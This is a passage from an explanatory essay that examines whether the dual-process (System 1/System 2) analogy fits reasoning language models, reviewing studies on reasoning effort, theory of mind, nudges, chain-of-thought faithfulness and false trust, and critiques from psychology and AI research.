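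He also said that deliberation helps little with recalling facts. Someone who does not know a person's date of birth can make an educated guess about the period, but more thought will not produce the date. In the Sequoia Capital interview he had contrasted the capital of Bhutan with a Sudoku puzzle. Trying enough possibilities will eventually solve the Sudoku, because a correct solution is easy to recognise, but checking a guess about Bhutan's capital is as hard as coming up with it. In OpenAI's early tests, users strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and mathematics but not for some language tasks, which fits this pattern.

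Tasks that now require System 2 may need only System 1 as models improve. Brown told Latent Space that GPT-4.5, which does not reason before answering, played tic-tac-toe reasonably well but made occasional mistakes, so perfect play still needed System 2. He thought a future GPT-6 might play perfectly with System 1 alone.

### From two systems to a dial

When o1 came out, users chose between it and GPT-4o, so System 1 and System 2 corresponded to two separate products. Brown said in 2025 that OpenAI wanted to replace the two with a single model, which would also remove the need for a router. A router is a program that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slow model.

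Many current models have a reasoning-effort setting, so the same network can answer immediately or reason at length. Researchers can also set an exact limit on reasoning length in some open models. When the reasoning reaches, say, 1,000 tokens, they insert the marker that ends it, and the model has to answer.

Moving from no reasoning to the lowest setting introduces intermediate tokens, and each higher setting changes only how many there are. The settings are therefore different amounts of reasoning, including none, rather than two separate systems. A model can also write more for a harder question at the same setting, which is a limited version of how people switch between the two systems. Brown said that o1 might spend a few seconds on an easy question and a few minutes on a difficult one.

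Letting users adjust how much a model reasons also makes it harder to say what the model can do. In the interview with Web Directions, Brown said that a model's capability depends on how much money a user puts into it. A test at a single setting therefore does not show whether more reasoning would remove an error or make it worse.

### Does more reasoning reduce human-like errors?

More reasoning has helped models count letters and resist preselected options. It has not reliably helped them work out what other people believe, and in one study it made them slightly more likely to follow a recommendation.

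Language models had largely stopped making some of the classic errors before reasoning models arrived. In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski published tests of OpenAI's models on puzzles like the bat and ball, and on questions with a false assumption that is easy to miss. As the earlier models grew larger, they increasingly gave the tempting wrong answers that people give. The ChatGPT models, based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, mostly avoided these errors, often by working through the problem in writing. But they remained accurate when the researchers prevented them from writing out their reasoning. The researchers concluded that the models' direct answers, the counterpart of System 1, had improved. Models can therefore avoid this kind of error without written reasoning, much as Brown expected for tic-tac-toe.

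Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, tested theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want or feel. They gave nine models three sets of multiple-choice questions. HiToM's questions involve nested beliefs, such as where Ann thinks Ben thinks an object is, with up to four layers, and some of its characters deceive others. ToMATO uses conversations, and ToMBench covers a wide range of mental states. The table compares accuracy without and with reasoning.

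| Models compared | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o3 | 60.7% → 74.7% | 82.2% → 81.7% | 79.7% → 81.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4% → 54.9% | 78.2% → 74.9% | 76.3% → 80.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | 55.8% → 48.1% | 70.5% → 64.8% | 67.4% → 72.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 58.6% → 68.0% | 73.2% → 71.4% | 75.4% → 77.5% |

The Qwen comparisons are the most direct because the same network gives the answers with and without reasoning. In every pair, reasoning raised the score on ToMBench and lowered it on ToMATO. On HiToM, o3's score fell from 83.8% at its lowest effort setting to 69.3% at its highest, while effort made almost no difference on the other two benchmarks.

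Gong and colleagues attribute the failures to excessive deliberation and to the models' search for reasons to pick one of the listed options. When they removed the options from HiToM, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 54.9% to 69.1%. Stopping a model once it had written "wait" too many times raised the score of one distilled version of R1 from 57.1% to 70.1%. Lightman had seen such backtracking as a breakthrough in mathematics, but in these tests too much of it seems to have been a sign that the model was going wrong.

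Part of the result may be due to a cap on output length. Gong and colleagues limited output to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, and DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is around that length. Some answers may be wrong only because the response hit the limit. That could also explain why Qwen3-8B improved to 70.6% when the researchers made it stop reasoning after 1,500 tokens and answer. But a moderate amount of reasoning did help in a separate comparison, where prompting DeepSeek-V3 to think step by step raised its HiToM score from 66.5% to 72.3%.

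*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (September 2026) examined nudges, which steer people by changing how a website presents options, without removing any. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues first had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic count letters in words. Accuracy rose from 80.3% with reasoning off to 99.3% with high reasoning effort, mostly because the models did better on made-up words that they could not have memorised.

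They then sent 3,600 agents based on these models to a simulated online grocery store, half with reasoning off and half with high reasoning effort. Each agent chose between two products in six categories. One group saw no nudge, another found one product already selected, and a third saw a label saying that one product had the highest customer satisfaction. The researchers varied which product they promoted, so an agent unaffected by the nudge should choose the promoted product about half the time.

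| Condition | Reasoning off | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Customer satisfaction label | 96% | 98% |

Halimeh and colleagues had predicted both changes from dual-process theory. Preselecting a product works on automatic thinking, so deliberation should weaken its effect, while a recommendation works only if the shopper considers it. Both changes are averages across models, which differed widely. With high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time instead of 84%, so the nudge had practically stopped working. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time, up from 91%.

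The result for preselected products is the better evidence that reasoning can counter an automatic bias, though most agents still accepted those products. The result for the label is harder to interpret, partly because the increase averaged only 2 percentage points. Also, when a shopper knows little else about the products, choosing the one customers like best is not clearly a mistake, unlike adopting a user's wrong guess, as LLaMA-2 did in the S2A tests.

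## Whether the analogy misleads

The grocery study used high reasoning effort as a stand-in for deliberation. Critics of the analogy doubt that the text a model writes before answering can stand in for deliberation, and some psychologists doubt that people have the kind of System 2 the analogy assumes.

### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, is among the most persistent critics of calling intermediate tokens thoughts. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper that he and eight colleagues presented at a leading machine learning conference in 2026, argues that this language gives users false confidence and leads to questionable research. He has used the two-system terms himself, however. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025)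 credits ordinary language models with "impressive System 1 capabilities" and says that System 2 capabilities such as planning had remained elusive.

Their main evidence comes from mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small transformers from scratch to find paths through grids 30 squares by 30. Each training example included a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, had solved the maze. At every step A* explores from the square with the lowest value of

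f = g + h

where g is the number of moves from the start to that square and h is the distance from there to the goal, ignoring walls. Since the rules are exact, the researchers could check whether each step a model wrote was valid. Nobody can do this reliably for pages of ordinary prose.

Models trained on correct records sometimes wrote invalid searches and still gave correct paths. Valmeekam and colleagues then paired each maze with the search record of a different maze. Models trained on these swapped records did about as well as the others, and better on types of maze that were not in the training data. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped records. To Kambhampati and colleagues, this suggests that models benefit from a consistent pattern in the training data, regardless of its meaning. They report a similar result for question answering, where models trained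 on wrong steps with right answers outperformed models trained on right steps.

They also cite Dualformer, which was trained on search records with parts missing. This is weaker evidence because an incomplete record of the right search still contains useful information about the maze.

The maze models were tiny and learned a single task, so they are a poor guide to what o1's steps contain. But they do show that intermediate tokens can help without making sense to a reader. Kambhampati and colleagues claim only that the tokens don't need a readable meaning, though they may have one.

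### How much the steps affect the answer

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026) reports that a model's performance barely suffers when researchers cut out half of its reasoning steps. In the study behind this result, *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025), Zhao, Sun and colleagues removed the steps that had the least effect on the answer. When they removed the most influential steps instead, accuracy fell quickly.

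To measure a step's influence, they slightly changed the numbers in it and recorded how far the probability of the model's original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The step's score is the average size of the two movements:

score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

A step counts as "decorative" if it scores 0.005 or less, meaning that it moves the probability by at most half a percentage point. On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 30% of Nemotron3-Super-120B's steps were decorative, as were about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's.

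Some of the decorative steps were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered numbers early in the chain of thought but left a later, correct check in place. The model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. A check that a model writes but does not use only looks like System 2 thinking. Other checks worked, as in a second example where the model used the check to recover the right answer.

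### False trust

Kambhampati's group fears that a fluent chain of thought will persuade people to accept wrong answers. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with high school graduates, who judged answers to difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each group had 25 participants, and each participant saw eight answers, four of them wrong.

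| Shown with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, the full chain of thought made participants accept more correct answers and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided argument made them accept more wrong answers, by about 4 percentage points, which is a small difference for groups of this size. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought make people accept answers whether or not they are correct.

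The participants' own ratings are better evidence for the fear. When they found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time but judged it correctly only 55.8% of the time, not much better than chance. Seeing arguments on both sides helped them most when the answer was wrong.

### Useful steps that are not a report

A chain of thought can be part of a computation without describing it. In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) compare a language model to a person whose memory is wiped every 10 seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. Between memory wipes, the person can read the board and add one word, so it makes sense to write down partial results. The board would be essential to the solution, but it would leave out most of the calculations and might use abbreviations nobody else understands.

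They give the example of the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). A program can compute each number from the ones before it, so it needs the list, but the list does not explain the method. The program could also add 10 to every number it stores and subtract it again before calculating. The stored list would then read 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who took it literally, but the final answer would still be correct.

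*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) supports this view. In tasks such as multiplication, removing everything except numbers and symbols from the chain of thought had little effect on performance. The models needed the intermediate results but mostly not the words around them.

This gives models something like working memory, one of the defining features of System 2. But Levy and colleagues point out that people use a notepad to supplement the memory in their heads, while a model has only the text to carry information from one token to the next. The swapped mazes are harder to explain this way, because a record of a different maze can't hold partial results for the current one unless the model uses the tokens as a private code, which is so far speculation.

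Kambhampati suggests instead that the tokens work like an addition to the prompt that makes the right answer easier to retrieve. According to Quanta Magazine, he compared this to mumbling to jog one's memory. That would explain the maze results, but it fits less well with the experiments on tracking rearranged objects, where only models that wrote out the intermediate orders did well.

People's accounts of their own reasoning, like those Wason's participants gave, are also unreliable. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often cannot observe the mental processes they describe, so an inaccurate report is no reason to deny that someone was deliberating. Psychologists instead test for deliberation by interfering with working memory and seeing what changes. The closest equivalent for a model is altering its written steps, as Zhao and colleagues did. They found that some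 of the text affected the model's answer, but much of it did not.

### One generator for steps and answers

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, object that a model's reasoning steps are "more of the same generation, not a System 2 that audits it". The same network writes the steps, the check and the answer, so whatever led it to make a mistake in a step may also lead it to miss that mistake when checking. Chuma and colleagues describe this part of their paper, which is mainly about a computer memory they designed, as interpretive conjecture. The ignored self-checks are at least consistent with their objection.

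Language models have been contrasted with AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system in which a learned network proposes mathematical proofs and a separate program, Lean, accepts or rejects them. Lean is an independent checker, but it doesn't show which of two failed attempts came closer to a proof, so the learned network still has to guide the search. People use deliberation both to guide their search and to check the results.

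However, dual-process theory does not require separate machinery. On Evans and Stanovich's view, or Frankish's, one network could do both kinds of processing, provided that writing out steps changes how it processes a problem rather than just prolonging what it was already doing. People are not independent judges of their own reasoning either. Chuma and colleagues describe a 2016 experiment in which more than half of the participants rejected their own argument when it was presented as someone else's.

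### Whether people have the System 2 of the analogy

The psychologist Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber use findings like that one to challenge the analogy's account of human thinking. In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning is itself intuitive, because someone working through an argument has to see intuitively, at each step, that a reason supports a conclusion. On this account, reasoning is a chain of intuitive inferences about reasons, with no separate mechanism behind it.

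Mercier and Sperber also think that reasoning serves mainly to justify oneself and persuade others. People are lazy and biased when they produce reasons, and much more demanding when they evaluate other people's. People who deliberate alone therefore often become more convinced of the view they started with. In one study that Chuma and colleagues cite, 9% of individuals solved Wason's selection task, compared with 75% of small groups that could discuss it.

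If critics such as Mercier and Sperber, Kruglanski and Gigerenzer, or De Neys are right, AI researchers have compared their models to a popular simplification of human thinking. The models may still resemble people, because the reasoner Mercier and Sperber describe, like Frankish's, is fairly close to a model that predicts one token at a time. Chuma and colleagues find this resemblance worrying. They compare a language model to a sophist, skilled at justification but without the scrutiny that keeps people honest when they argue.

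Mercier and Sperber's theory also leaves the working-memory experiments standing, since their results hold whether or not deliberation has its own mechanism.

### Whether models lack the necessary knowledge

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture* (2024), the cognitive scientist Ron Sun accepts that language models match human intuition well but argues that they lack explicit thinking. He divides the mind by how it represents knowledge rather than by speed. Intuition relies on associations and statistical patterns, while explicit thinking manipulates symbols by rules that apply in the same way whatever the symbols stand for. Clarion, his model of the mind, has four subsystems, each with a neural network at the bottom level and symbols and rules at the top. He proposes using language models to improve the bottom level.

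If Sun is right, writing more text would not by itself turn intuition into System 2. But the models he discusses, such as GPT-4, were not reasoning models, and he allows that larger models might eventually acquire full symbolic abilities. A relevant test in Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam's 2025 paper used planning puzzles about stacking blocks, in an ordinary version and in one that disguised the names of all the objects and actions. A solver that follows the rules should do equally well on both.

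| Model | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |

o1-preview could apply unfamiliar rules in a way that GPT-4o could not, which counts against a firm limit on what language models can do. Its score still fell by 45 percentage points when only the names changed, so it was not yet handling symbols as Sun describes.

Sun would keep a separate symbolic component even if models mastered symbols, partly because people could inspect and control it more easily. That is a reason to choose a particular design, but it is irrelevant to whether existing models reason.

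Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2026), in *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure*, looked directly for the missing knowledge. They built word networks for people and for two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, starting from the same set of about 12,000 words. Each network had three layers. The first represented System 1 and linked words by free association, such as "doctor" and "sick". The other two represented System 2 and linked words to their definitions and to related categories, such as "doctor" and "medical professional".

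In the human network, all three layers had distinct structures. In both models, the association and category layers overlapped so much that Abramski and colleagues could merge them with little loss of information. They also measured gender stereotypes by activating a word such as "woman" and tracking how strongly the activation spread to words such as "nurse". On all four topics tested, human stereotypes were stronger in the association layer than in the other two. The models showed no consistent pattern. The researchers conclude that structured knowledge helps regulate bias in people but not in language models.

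The comparison is flawed because the human layers came from different sources, while each language model produced all three of its own. Thousands of volunteers supplied the human associations, but the definitions and categories came from WordNet, a reference database compiled by specialists. The specialists' work may be part of the reason the human layers look more distinct and the System 2 layers less biased. Neither model was a reasoning model, and the study did not compare answers given with and without intermediate tokens, so it provides little evidence about what deliberation adds.

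### Apple's "Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the best-known critique of reasoning models. They tested models on puzzles of increasing difficulty, such as the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs. Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but beyond a certain point the accuracy of both fell to zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models also began to write less, even though they had not reached their token limit.

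Critics replied that some of the puzzles required impossibly long answers. A Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767, and a model that cannot list them all may still be able to write a short program that does. This objection is fair for the largest puzzles, but it does not explain why models reasoned less while still well within their output limits.

That decline resembles the way people put in less effort when a task seems hopeless. But Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. If he is right, the resemblance to giving up was an accident of one generation of models. Nor was the collapse a permanent limit on what models can achieve by writing out their reasoning. Reasoning models have since won gold medals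 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in May 2026 one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics.

### Likeness of behaviour and likeness of mechanism

A more modest defence of the analogy is that it describes only how models behave, not how they work inside. Sun thinks this distinction matters little for intuition, because a system that shows a reasonably broad range of intuitive behaviour probably has intuition. By the same argument, a model with a broad enough range of deliberate behaviour would probably have System 2, although Sun does not draw that conclusion. To show such breadth, a model would have to resemble people both in when it needs to think and in when thinking makes its performance worse.

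In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers who named part of a program "UNDERSTAND" were assuming what they needed to prove. He advised calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Similarly, renaming System 2 thinking "answering after intermediate tokens" changes neither the explanation based on serial computation nor the exam results. The psychological name is useful only if it helps researchers use findings about people to predict something about models that they would not predict from the neutral name.

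If intermediate tokens are like thinking time, one might expect models to write more on problems that people find harder. A 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues reported that thinking takes similar effort in reasoning models and people, but researchers questioned in two 2026 replies whether such correlations show a shared way of reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues found that the link between output length and problem difficulty does not always hold outside the training data. They gave a model trained on complex mazes an open grid with no walls between start and goal. The A* algorithm needs very little searching there, but the model often wrote extremely long searches and in many cases ran out of space.

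The analogy also predicts that deliberation should sometimes make models perform worse, as it does people. For example, witnesses who describe a face in words are less able to pick it out of a line-up afterwards. Chuma and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Ryan Liu and colleagues tested models on tasks where verbal thinking is known to harm human performance. Step-by-step reasoning also lowered the models' accuracy at recognising faces, learning statistical patterns and classifying items by rules with exceptions. Unlike the neutral name, the analogy gave a reason to expect this result.

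Reasoning step by step did not hurt models on every task where it hurts people. It makes people worse at spotting logical inconsistencies, for example, but it did not make models worse. Liu and colleagues explain this by arguing that models share only some of the constraints on human thought. Predicting which tasks will follow the human pattern therefore requires knowing which constraints models share, and that depends on how the models work.
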